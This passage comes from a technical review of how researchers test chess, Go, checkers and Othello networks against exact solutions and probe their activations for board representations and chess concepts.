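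Nobody knows how often these programs make mistakes in most chess positions, because the correct moves are unknown. Tablebases give the correct moves in endgames. A group at the University of Alberta has used exact solutions to test chess and Go programs.

### Chess engines against tablebases

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela Chess Zero on all the three- and four-piece endings that they considered non-trivial. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. They compared a strong network with a weak one from early in training, each playing alone and with a search of 400 simulations. Each simulation extends one line of play and uses the network to evaluate the position it reaches.

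| Ending | Positions | Mistakes, weak network | Weak with search | Strong network | Strong with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three pieces, all endings tested | 54,031 | 568 | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 175,623 | 12,740 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 3,750 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 6,097 | 252 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 41,763 | 20,884 | 423 |
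| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 449,807 | 46,981 | 6,132 | 13 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 643,187 | 60,605 | 13,227 | 196 |

In the four-piece endings, the weak network without search made a mistake in one position in ten, and the strong network without search in about one in 430. Search reduced the strong network's error rate to about one position in 29,000, while a tablebase player would make no mistakes.

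These figures measure only whether each move preserves the position's theoretical result (win, draw or loss), so a player that never made progress towards mate could still score perfectly. Haque and colleagues did not establish how often Leela would keep a winning position but end up with a draw under the fifty-move rule.

Small error rates also add up over a game. In queen against rook, the strong network on its own made a mistake in 0.25 per cent of positions. If those mistakes occurred at random, it would spoil about one in thirteen of the wins that take 31 moves, even if it otherwise always took the shortest route.

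Haque and colleagues grouped positions by difficulty to see where the mistakes cluster. They measured difficulty by the distance to mate in won positions, and by the longest mate that a losing move would allow in drawn ones. In queen against rook, the strong network without search made mistakes even close to mate. Search corrected all of these, and the only remaining mistakes were in positions with long mates.

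The network alone also made more mistakes at distances that few positions have. It had probably seen fewer such positions in training, though Haque and colleagues did not count them. This pattern is consistent both with learning general rules from examples and with storing individual positions.

Search occasionally led to a worse move. In one position, the network without search chose the winning king move, but a short search switched to a drawing move because the network slightly overrated the resulting position. In another, the search needed about 12,000 simulations to find a win. The Alberta group also tested Leela on a random 1 per cent of the positions in a five-piece ending (king, queen and rook against king and queen). Leela played drawn positions much less accurately than won ones.

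In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller compared the two engines on endings with three to five pieces, using a 1 per cent sample of the five-piece ones. Using their networks alone, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47 per cent of won positions and 1.67 per cent of drawn ones, and Leela in 1.32 and 1.07 per cent. The comparison is not quite like for like, because Stockfish's network evaluates positions and does not score moves. Sadmine and colleagues also set both engines to a rating of 2850, so the figures do not show either at full strength. Leela made 173 mistakes with a queen against a lone king, an ending in which the strong network in the earlier study made none.

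Both engines had the most trouble with drawn positions in queen against rook, where Stockfish made mistakes in 9.6 per cent of positions and Leela in 4.6 per cent. Among the five-piece endings, bishop and knight against pawn was the hardest for both. Searching 400 positions greatly reduced both engines' mistakes in four of the endings where their results differed most, and Leela still made fewer.

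Sadmine and colleagues also looked at won positions in which the defender had a single pawn left. With queen and rook against pawn, the pawn was under attack in 87 per cent of the positions that Stockfish got wrong, compared with 57.5 per cent of those it played correctly. From these figures, Stockfish's error rate was about 0.39 per cent with the pawn attacked and 0.08 per cent with it safe. Stockfish played nearly all of these positions correctly, but most of its mistakes came where a person would usually take the pawn if possible, and that simple rule would often have helped. Leela's mistakes did not follow this pattern. In rook against pawn, only 3.4 per cent came with the pawn under attack.

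### Go endings with exact answers

Go players add stones to the board, so the game does not shrink towards a few pieces and nobody can build a tablebase for its endings. But some Go endings have exact solutions, because safe stones divide the board into small, independent regions. A solver can work out each region separately and then combine the results, much as Bouton's rule combines the piles in Nim.

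In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) used such a solver to test KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. They started with 22 problems from a book by the mathematicians Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. In each, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play. They also tested KataGo on an equivalent version of each problem with clearer borders, and on 126 positions from perfectly played continuations.

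| Test set | Strong network alone | With a search of 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| 22 original problems | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| 22 modified problems | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| 126 positions from perfect games | 94.3% | 98.3% |

More search did not reliably help. As Husna and Müller raised the search limit from 100 to 102,400 positions, the strong network's success rate rose and then began to fall. In one problem, KataGo had not found the only winning move after searching more than 200,000 positions. It estimated White's chance of winning at about a third, although White can force a win.

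The solver and KataGo also played games from the positions in the perfect-game set. KataGo kept the win in 90.8 per cent of these games (109 of 120, according to the group's talk).

KataGo often made mistakes in endings with long corridors of territory worth nearly the same amount. The network had not learned their exact values and often chose a small capture worth slightly less. In perfect-game positions where one move clearly gained the most in its own region, the strong network on its own chose that move 82.4 per cent of the time, though it chose a winning move 92.6 per cent of the time. Training rewards winning, so it does little to teach the network which of several winning moves gains the most.

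Berlekamp and Wolfe's problems are a hard sample, much like the record tablebase wins, because they are decided by half a point, unlike most Go games. But the result is similar to the one for Nim, which also has a compact mathematical method for perfect play that a network trained by self-play did not fully learn.

### A network in place of a checkers database

The engines learned from whole games, whereas Jiuqi Wang trained networks directly on databases of exact results to find out how well a network could replace them (*Deep Dive on Checkers Endgame Data*, 2023). Wang used the endgame databases of Chinook, the program that Schaeffer's team used to solve checkers. These databases hold about 40 trillion positions, and nobody has reduced them to a few rules that people can use.

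Wang trained a small network to classify positions as won, lost or drawn, then tested it on 57.8 million positions with two to seven pieces that were not in its training data. He repeated this with smaller training sets. He also tried a one-move search, which applies the network to every position that a legal move can reach and uses those predictions to work out the result of the current position.

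| Training positions | Network alone | With one-move search |
|---|---|---|
| 202 million | 95.46% | 93.30% |
| 20 million | 95.11% | 95.72% |
| 2 million | 93.27% | 93.33% |
| 202,000 | 90.79% | 93.40% |

None of the test positions were among the 202,000 training positions, so the network must have generalised. It is less clear how much the network learned about the game. Many positions are probably easy because one side has more pieces, and drawn positions were the hardest in every test.

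The one-move search helped with three of the four training sets, but not with the largest. Wang suggests that the search gave the network positions unlike those it had trained on. Using the search only when the network was less than 80 per cent confident raised the best result to 95.95 per cent.

He then tested networks on databases they had not trained on. A network trained on four-piece positions correctly classified 82.7 per cent of six-piece positions. One trained on five-piece positions correctly classified 82.9 per cent of seven-piece positions, but recognised only 20.6 per cent of the draws. In those seven-piece positions, one side always has four pieces and the other three, so favouring the side with more pieces might explain much of the score.

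In another experiment, Wang kept the early layers of a network trained on smaller databases and retrained only its last part on seven-piece positions. It reached about 95 per cent, close to the 95.84 per cent of a network trained entirely on those positions. He concluded that the early layers had learned features of checkers that apply across databases. But a network with random, untrained early layers reached 90.32 per cent when its last part was trained the same way, so the learned features added only about five percentage points.

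For exact play, the network also needs a list of its mistakes, just as Garrido Merchán's networks stored exceptions to general rules. Wang estimated the combined size of the network and list for the databases with two to five pieces. The network got 99.4 per cent of their 146 million positions right and took up 2.13 megabytes. Listing the roughly 909,000 exceptions would take another 4.33 megabytes. Chinook's own compression stores the same databases without error in 1.52 megabytes.

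Wang also hoped to extract features that people could understand, but he did not obtain any. He thinks the network probably found general patterns of checkers, and he leaves how to read them to future work. His results give no example of a network turning a table into human knowledge, but they don't show that it can't be done, because he did not develop a method for reading the features.

### Grandmaster strength without search

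For the whole of chess, researchers can use a strong engine as the standard instead of a table. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 530 million different positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position to estimate the chance of winning after it, which gave 15.3 billion examples.

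They trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's estimate from a position and a move. To play, a program lists the legal moves, the network estimates the chance of winning after each, and the program plays the best. Nothing outside the network tries out replies. (Whether the network computes them internally is a separate question, which intervention experiments address.)

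In fast games against people on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895, which Ruoss and colleagues place at grandmaster level. Against other programs its rating was only 2299. They suggest several reasons, including that people often resign lost positions while programs play on, and that programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

It also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles, where it had to find every move of the solution. Only 1.33 per cent of the starting positions had appeared in training, so a table of the training positions would have scored far lower. This is stronger evidence of generalisation than the checkers results, because the positions come from all stages of the game and many puzzles are hard for people.

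The network did not match its teacher, Stockfish, which with 50 milliseconds per move solved 99.8 per cent of the puzzles and had a rating about 400 points higher in a tournament among the programs. Ruoss and colleagues could not say whether larger networks would close the gap. ChessFormer, a design from the Leela Chess Zero team, does better with networks of similar size. Even an exact copy of Stockfish would not play perfectly, because Stockfish makes mistakes at that speed.

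In winning positions, the network could switch between plans without making progress. Stockfish's training estimates counted every forced mate as a 100 per cent chance of winning, so the network was not trained to prefer a mate in three to a mate in five. Programs that use bitbases, the tables that leave out distances to mate, have the same weakness. Ruoss and colleagues worked around the problem by using Stockfish to choose among the network's top moves when all of them seemed to win easily, so the network's rating depended partly on search.

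### Legal moves in unfamiliar games

A network can play well without having learned the rules completely. This is easiest to test with networks that receive only a list of moves and predict the next one. Researchers often check whether the predicted move is legal, but Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that this check can be very weak.

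They imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 spaces high, that continues until the board is full. A move is illegal only if its column is full. A network that always gave the seven columns equal probability would encode nothing about the board and could be replaced by a table with a single entry, yet it would predict a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

Vafa and colleagues propose two stricter tests. The compression test uses two lists of moves that lead to the same position, so the same continuations should be legal after both. The network fails if it accepts a continuation after one list but not after the other. The distinction test uses two lists that lead to different positions and checks whether the network identifies the continuations that are legal after the first but not the second. Precision is the share of the continuations it identifies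 that meet this condition, and recall is the share of all continuations meeting the condition that it identifies.

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to two networks trained on Othello, a game in which players place discs on a board and turn over the opponent's. One network had learned from championship games and the other from artificially generated games. In a third test, they replaced some of a network's moves with random legal ones, which they call detours, and measured how often the network still played a fully legal game.

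| Training games | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Legal games, no detours | Legal games, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Artificial | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Both networks always played legally without detours, but the championship network almost always made an illegal move when detours were introduced. The artificial games probably covered many positions that good players avoid.

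The first two tests may be unfair to a network trained on good players' games. They count a move as accepted only if the network gives it a probability above 1 per cent, and a legal blunder may fall below that because experts rarely play it. In a similar experiment with taxi routes in Manhattan, one network's compression score rose from 0.10 to 0.70 when Vafa and colleagues lowered the threshold to one in a million. The detour test avoids this problem because it only checks whether the network's own choices are legal. The championship network's failure on that test is therefore better evidence that the network had not learned the rules for unfamiliar positions.

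A table listing the legal moves after every possible sequence of moves would score perfectly on all three tests without a world model. But such a table would be too large to store for Othello, and a table of only the training games would have no entry for a new game reached by a detour. The second network's success is therefore good evidence that it tracks the position in some form, but not that it has any strategic concepts.

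In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) extended this work to chess. They trained 24 networks on random or real games and had each play Black against an opponent whose moves were always legal but chosen to make the network play an illegal one. The most effective method was to choose the move after which the network gave the highest probability to some illegal reply.

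Every network could be made to play an illegal move. One trained on 10 million random games did so in 67.3 per cent of games against a White player moving at random, and in 97.2 per cent against the most effective method. A network trained on 16 million real games made an illegal move in 10.7 per cent of games against random moves. This doesn't fit the simple claim that random training games are best for learning the rules, though networks trained on real games may checkmate a random opponent sooner, which would give them fewer chances to make an illegal move.

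Counting failures per game makes a small error rate per move look large. A network that made an illegal move 1 per cent of the time would make at least one in about half of all games in which it made 70 moves. Balogh and Jelasity call a network sound only if it never makes an illegal move after any legal sequence of moves, so one counterexample is enough to fail a network, even one with a mostly accurate model of the board. A network that plays legally throughout nine out of ten games against random moves must be doing much more than recalling its training games.

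### Opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

An opponent can also look for weaknesses in how a program plays. In "Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained programs solely to beat KataGo. According to Husna and Müller, these programs won over 99 per cent of games when KataGo played without search and more than 97 per cent when it used some search.

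Haque and colleagues describe two attacks. In the first, KataGo passed when it was far ahead, even though passing lost the game immediately. They attribute this to a programmer's oversight that was easy to fix, so it is poor evidence about what the network had learned. The second, the cyclic attack, does expose a flaw in how KataGo evaluates the game, because it exploits errors in how the program assesses surrounded stones.

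A complete table of Go results would be immune to both attacks, although it would contain no concept of a surrounded group. A system's success or failure against attacks is therefore not evidence of whether it has concepts. A table that covered only positions from training would lose to almost anyone, because every game soon reaches a new position. KataGo beats the strongest people and loses to one unusual plan, as we would expect if it used general methods with a gap in them. The chess masters who became confused when Thompson's program separated its king and rook had a similar gap.

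### Changed rules and new tasks

Failure under changed rules does not distinguish a player with a table from one with a strategic concept. Suppose players in the take-one-or-two game may now also take three counters. The old table is wrong, since a pile of 3 is now won and a pile of 4 is lost. A player who leaves multiples of three also fails, because the right rule is now to leave multiples of four. A player with a transition model could change the model to fit the new rules and work out the new results.

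Some researchers have used Chess960 to test concept probes. It shuffles the pieces at the start but hardly changes the rules, so it mainly tests generalisation to unfamiliar positions.

New tasks are more informative if they use the same positions for a different purpose. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) took networks trained to predict Othello moves and trained each further on a small dataset in which every board position had a random label of 0 or 1. They then looked at the labels each network predicted for new lists of moves, and repeated the process with many sets of labels.

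If the network relies on the board, it should give two lists of moves the same label when they lead to the same board. Lists that lead to different boards should not consistently get the same label. Vafa and colleagues score both properties, with 1 as the best possible result.

A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating equal boards alike, almost the same as an untrained one. For telling different boards apart, the trained network scored 0.62 and the untrained one 0.84. After Othello training, four other types of network became better at treating equal boards alike but worse at telling different boards apart.

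Vafa and colleagues found a likely reason. The trained networks tended to group together different boards that allow the same legal moves. When the researchers trained a network to predict the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the same legal moves as the real one.

Such a network resembles the three-state model of the counter game, except that what it keeps is the set of legal moves.

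A look-up table with one entry per list of moves could not carry a label from one list to another that leads to the same board, but a program that tracks the board and uses a table with one entry per board could do so perfectly. The test therefore checks for a state representation rather than strategic concepts, which would not help with random labels.

When Vafa and colleagues trained the networks on new tasks, such as judging which player had more discs on the board, the networks with better scores generally learned them better. A low score means that a network does not readily use the full board when it learns something new. Its activations could still represent the board, but in a form that a little extra training does not bring into use.

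## Looking for the board position inside networks

Behavioural tests can suggest that a network tracks the board position, and researchers can use a probe to look for the position directly in the activations. Most such searches use networks that receive only a list of moves, because a network that takes the board as input, such as Leela Chess Zero's, already has the position. According to *MetaOthello* (2026), interpretability researchers now largely use "world model" to mean a state representation rather than a transition model.

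### Othello-GPT

The founding case is Othello-GPT, a network trained to continue games of Othello (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022, *Emergent World Representations*). In Othello, each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, but the list of moves shows only where players placed each disc.

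Othello-GPT is a transformer with eight layers and about 25 million parameters. Its input is a list of moves, each represented by an arbitrary symbol for one of the 60 playable squares, with no information about which squares are neighbours. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 games by expert players. The first version's top prediction for the next move was illegal in 0.01 per cent of cases and the second's in 5.17 per cent, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained network.

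As a check for memorisation, the network was trained without any game that began with one particular opening move, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on test games it had never seen rose only to 0.02 per cent.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network. The table gives the share of squares each probe got wrong at its best layer.

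| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on expert games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) objects that the nonlinear probe, rather than the network, may have computed the board. Results from the untrained network partly answer this objection. Its activations also carry information about the moves, yet the same kind of probe got a quarter of the squares wrong. Training must therefore have taught the network to do much of the computation, although the probe might still have completed the last step.

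Li and colleagues also tested whether the network uses this information. They gave it part of a game, changed its activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, and let it finish its prediction. They then compared the network's top N predictions with the N legal moves on the edited board and counted the moves wrongly included or left out. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On a second set of boards, which no legal game can produce and which a table of past games would therefore not contain, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

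### "Mine" and "theirs"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe also works if it classifies each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. This change raised accuracy from 75 to 99.6 per cent.

The labels matter because "mine" means black on Black's turns and white on White's. To recover the colour, a probe has to compute the exclusive-or of ownership and whose turn it is, which no weighted sum can do. A linear probe can still find the empty squares, since a square stays full once someone has played there. Averaged over a game, a little under half the squares are empty. A probe that got those right and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 73 per cent, close to what the black-and-white probe achieved.

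Nanda and colleagues report that probes of an untrained network are about 35 per cent accurate, while Li and colleagues' figures imply more than 70 per cent. The lower figure is a doubtful baseline, because a probe that always answered "empty" would get nearly half the squares right. The improvement from training is smaller against the higher baseline, but still large.

The linear probes also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a fixed vector to the activations to change a disc's owner, which cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Erasing a disc in the same way cut the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

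Another probe identified which discs the latest move had flipped. Of the representations the study found in Othello-GPT, this is the closest to a transition model, because it encodes the difference between one position and the next. But it concerns a move already made, so it does not show that the network works out where possible future moves would lead.

*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) looked for the rules of the game in a network's activations. The researchers trained linear probes that separate legal from illegal moves and distinguish three kinds of violation: playing on an occupied square, capturing nothing, and making a move that only the opponent could make. They also tried to detect illegal moves without training a probe, by measuring how far the activations shift from one move to the next. Given one illegal and one legal move, this measure ranks the illegal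 one higher about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. So the activations carry information about legality, but much of it is hard to find without labelled examples.

### The network trained on expert games

The probe's error rate was more than five times as high for the network trained on expert games as for the one trained on random games. This gap does not show that learning good moves produces a worse model of the board, because the expert network had learned to imitate people rather than to win, and the two networks differed in more than the quality of the games they were trained on.

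One difference is that the random-game network was trained on nearly 180 times as many games. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on both types of game. GPT-2 made illegal moves 17.7 per cent of the time when trained on 20,000 expert games and 26.8 per cent when trained on 20,000 random ones. The other six models also did better with expert games when trained from scratch.

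This comparison favours data as the explanation, but it is not conclusive. Each network was predicting the kind of game it had trained on, and expert games are probably more predictable, so a network might find a legal move by following familiar patterns. Yuan and Søgaard showed that the activations of different networks resemble one another after a suitable rotation, but they did not use probes to measure how accurately each network represented the board. The resemblance could arise partly because the networks all encode something simpler, such as the number of moves played.

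Evidence from chess also suggests that the training data matters. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the expert Othello network had seen too few games. He trained networks on 16 million human chess games, and a linear probe then classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly. Training on human games can therefore produce an accurate board representation. But chess is a different game, and Karvonen's data came from a public website whose players vary widely in strength, so the games may also have been more varied than those in championship Othello.

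The two Othello networks also had different tasks. For the network trained on random games, the best prediction gives every legal move the same probability, so it needs to track every disc that affects which moves are legal. The network trained on expert games needs to predict which moves a strong player would choose, and some discs may not affect that choice. If so, training does less to make the network represent the whole board, as with value-equivalent models.

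Li and colleagues have some evidence that the networks use the board differently. They edited one square at a time and measured the effect on the top prediction. In the random network, the squares that mattered were almost always those that made the move legal. In the expert network, many squares outside the captured line mattered as well, even though its representation of the board was less accurate than the random network's.

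A third possibility is that expert games cover too few kinds of position. This fits Vafa and colleagues' finding that detours led the expert network to make illegal moves. Cao and colleagues go further and argue that such a network is probably memorising the statistics of its training games, even when nearly all its moves are legal and the board can be decoded from it almost perfectly. That overstates how well the board can be decoded from this network, since the best probe still got 9.4 per cent of squares wrong.

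To separate these explanations, researchers would need to train identical networks on equal numbers of expert and random games and probe the networks on the same positions. The existing results are good evidence that the shortage of games mattered, but they do not show how much of the gap it explains.

### A board built from local rules

A person following an Othello game updates the board after every move, up to 60 times. Nanda and colleagues point out that Othello-GPT cannot do this because it has only eight layers to carry out successive steps. It has to process many moves in parallel.

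A transformer can easily find the empty squares because attention, the part that passes information between places in the list, gives it access to which squares players have used. After the first round of attention, a probe separated empty from occupied squares with 98.9 per cent accuracy.

Working out who owns each disc is harder. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule that earlier researchers found in a single neuron in the network. If the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is right when the move has captured the discs on B4 and C4 by trapping them between A4 and a disc of the same colour on D4. If D4 is empty, the move has captured nothing along that line, and the push is wrong.

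Such rules can still produce a correct board because the network adds up their effects. One rule may push a square towards "theirs" while several others push it towards "mine", and later layers can correct earlier errors. Probe accuracy rises over successive layers, as one would expect from this account. Some researchers call this a "bag of heuristics", meaning a large collection of separate, often correct rules, each tied to a small part of the board.

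Singh and colleagues searched for these rules automatically. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict its activation from the contents of the squares, the latest move and the discs that move had turned over. Each tree applied at most four tests in a row. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons respond to patterns that make a particular move legal. When Singh and colleagues replaced the well-explained neurons with their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately.

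They also switched off the neurons linked to one pattern that makes a move legal, then compared positions containing that pattern with positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. With squares near the centre excluded, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4 per cent of positions with the targeted pattern and 7.9 per cent of the others. The neurons therefore do what the rules describe, but in most positions other parts of the network kept the probability from falling that far. Singh and colleagues also mention mechanisms for flipping discs that do not follow rules of this kind.

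Whether this collection counts as a world model depends partly on the definition. The one that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg proposed in 2025 requires only that a simple function can recover the state from the activations, and Othello-GPT meets it regardless of how the network computes the state. Freeborn's *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) also requires an internal model that captures real regularities more compactly than a list of cases and supports reliable predictions. Freeborn allows for degrees of understanding, and calls competence spread over many locally reliable pieces "fractured understanding".

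By that standard, Othello-GPT does much better than a table. A move can capture in eight directions and take from one to six discs in each. Only 960 combinations of playable square, direction and number of captured discs fit on the board, so a few thousand neurons could check for all of them. A list of positions would be enormously longer. The network is still less economical than a person, who uses the same rule on every line.

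Othello-GPT's local rules may also be more systematic than they look. If a computer took a short loop that checks every line on the board and ran all the checks at once, an observer would see hundreds of separate checks and no loop. The local rules could likewise be a parallel form of one general rule, with errors. To find out, researchers would need to test whether the rules for different squares follow a common pattern or are separate approximations.

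The network may not always use the whole board to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, correct legal moves increasingly appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board. Most empty squares are legal late in the game, so simpler clues may be enough to predict them. Yet editing the network's internal board in late positions still changed the predictions as expected, with 0.11 errors on average instead of 1.99. The network seems to use both the board and some shortcuts.

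*Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the edits show that the network uses a board representation to make predictions, but argues that calling this representation a world model does not by itself justify broader claims about understanding. A narrower version of this point applies to chess and Othello. All the rules described so far concern where discs are and which moves are legal, and none of them helps to choose between two legal moves.

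### Board tracking in chess networks

Karvonen's chess networks read ordinary game records one character at a time. The larger one had 50 million parameters and chose legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time. It could not have done this by repeating whole games, because all 100 games in a sample of its play had departed from the training data by the tenth turn. The probe was 99.6 per cent accurate, compared with 74.7 per cent for an untrained network.

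To test whether the network used its representation of the board, Karvonen chose a piece the network was about to move and erased it from the activations, leaving the written record of the game unchanged. The network's next moves were legal on the altered board 92 per cent of the time, compared with 40.5 per cent without the edit. The edit also made the representation of some other pieces less distinct, which may explain some of the remaining illegal moves.

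In one respect, a chess board is easier to compute than an Othello board. Most chess moves affect only two squares, so a square usually holds the last piece that arrived there, unless that piece has since left. A network can therefore look back for the latest relevant move without updating the board step by step. However, the notation "Nf3" records that a knight moved to f3 but not which knight or from where, so the network must work out which square is now empty. Earlier work had shown that networks represent the board, but not how they compute it. *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations*, a 2025 workshop paper by Mei, proposes an algorithm by which a GPT-2-style transformer trained on games in this notation does so.

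Davis and colleagues trained a 12-layer network on 94 million games, using a notation that gives each move's starting and finishing squares. They found that its activations were consistent when different orders of moves led to the same board, unlike the predictions of the expert Othello network in Vafa and colleagues' tests. Their edits with linear probes succeeded 88 per cent of the time, measured by the probability that the network then gave to legal moves. Edits based on sparse autoencoders, which break activations into a larger set of features with few active at once, succeeded only 41 per cent of the time.

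Davis and colleagues' probes decoded the board most accurately from the later layers, but their edits to the network's representation of the board worked best in earlier ones. By the later layers, the network may already have used the board to choose a move. A probe can therefore be very accurate at a layer where editing the representation has little effect.

### What a probe would report on a table

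Imagine pointing a probe at a tablebase written as a neural network, with one exact-match unit per position. The activations for position i are a list eᵢ with a single 1 in place i and 0 everywhere else, and a linear probe with weights W and constant b computes

W eᵢ + b = wᵢ + b

where wᵢ is the part of W that belongs to position i. Every position has its own weights, which no other position affects. Training can set them to give any answer at all, so the probe can fit pins, passed pawns or the results of coin tosses equally well.

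Suppose the table covers 100,000 positions, of which 30 per cent contain a pin, and a researcher trains the probe on a random half. It can reach 100 per cent accuracy on that half. For a position in the other half, the relevant unit was 0 throughout training, so the probe's weights for that unit never changed. If they started at zero, the probe's output depends only on its constant term, and it predicts "no pin" every time. It scores about 70 per cent, no better than a guess made without seeing the board. A nonlinear probe has no additional information to use, because nothing connects the unit for one position to the unit for another.

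A probe that succeeds on new positions rules out a pure lookup table at that layer. If it finds pins in positions it has not seen, for example, the activations for positions with pins must have something in common. Researchers should separate the training and test sets by position, not just by game, because many games share the same opening positions.

Even a table can pass this test if the researcher probes its input or output. The input contains the board, from which a suitable probe could work out whether there is a pin. The output contains the result or the distance to mate, which are related to many concepts. For example, a king about to be mated is often at the edge of the board, so a probe could use a short distance to mate to predict "king at the edge" better than chance, even though the table contains no such concept. Researchers therefore need to check how well the same probe does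 on the input alone and on the output alone.

### Controls for probes

Researchers can also train a probe on the activations of an untrained network as a check. The network's random weights scramble the input but preserve some of its information, so the probe may recover part of the board even in positions not used to train the probe. Only the improvement over this baseline is evidence of what training the network added.

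Another control replaces the real labels with random ones. Hewitt and Liang introduced it for language in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and measured how well a probe learned these labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. On a network with one unit per word, a probe could memorise both sets of labels, so its selectivity on words it saw in training would be near zero. In their tests on parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than nonlinear ones with similar accuracy.

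Random labels do not completely isolate the probe's contribution. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated such a test with an untrained network and found much lower accuracy on the random labels, so the result depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the ideal system for the random task is a pure memoriser, so the task has little in common with real language. For chess, random labels can still serve as a limited check on training accuracy. If a probe fits them as well as it fits pins on its training positions, its accuracy on those positions is not evidence that the network represents pins.

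Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, suggests reading every score against a floor, which is how well some simple part of the input predicts the property, and a ceiling, which is the best that anyone could do with the full input:

share of headroom recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For Othello, a natural baseline is a board on which every disc keeps the colour it had when a player placed it. This baseline ignores captures, so a probe must beat it to provide evidence that the network tracks them. Garg re-examined four influential probing studies, including one on the Othello board, against a baseline computed from the input text alone. Some of the studies' claims held up, but the input text largely explained the results behind others.

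These controls guard against successes that mean little, but a failed probe can also mislead. Li and colleagues' linear probes failed on a network that encoded nearly the whole board, because they classified pieces as black or white while the network represented them as "mine" or "theirs". In Othello, the researchers knew what a complete description of the board contains and had only a few labelling schemes to try, whereas nobody has a complete list of the strategic concepts that a chess network might use.

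## Looking for human and new chess concepts inside networks

Programmers have written many chess concepts into engines as functions that take a position and return a number. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used the outputs of such functions as labels for probes in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, the first large study of its kind. AlphaZero suited the purpose because it had learned chess entirely from games against itself, whereas a network trained on human games might encode human concepts just because it has to imitate people.

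### Human concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues count any function of the position as a concept. They took scores from the engine Stockfish 8 for king safety, mobility, threats, space and other features, along with its total score for the position. They also wrote 116 concepts of their own, including forks, pins and many details of pawn structure. The positions came from 100,000 human games, and no test position appeared in the training set, so a pure look-up policy would have failed.

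The probes were linear. Each layer of the network has 16,384 activations, and a penalty on the weights made each probe rely on only a small fraction of them. For concepts with a range of values, the score was

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c is the concept's value in a test position, ĉ is the probe's prediction and c̄ is the average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, McGrath and colleagues rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1.

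They probed all 20 layers at many points in a training run of a million steps. At first the probes could hardly predict Stockfish's total score. They began to improve after 16,000 steps, and by 64,000 steps they scored above 0.75 after ten layers. Many other concepts started to become readable at about 32,000 steps, when the network was also beginning to prefer standard openings. A second training run gave very similar results.

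Different concepts also became readable at different depths. Whether a player can capture the enemy queen became readable over the first few layers. Each layer combines information only from neighbouring squares, so connecting a bishop with a queen on the far side of the board takes several layers. The threat of mate in one became easier to read all the way through the network.

As a control, McGrath and colleagues trained the same probes on the network's input. Many concepts were easier to predict from the activations than from the input, so the network had partly computed them. They did not run a similar control on the output. This matters for Stockfish's total score because AlphaZero's network outputs an estimate of who will win, and any good estimate will resemble Stockfish's. Pins and forks are better evidence of strategic concepts because they are less closely tied to the result.

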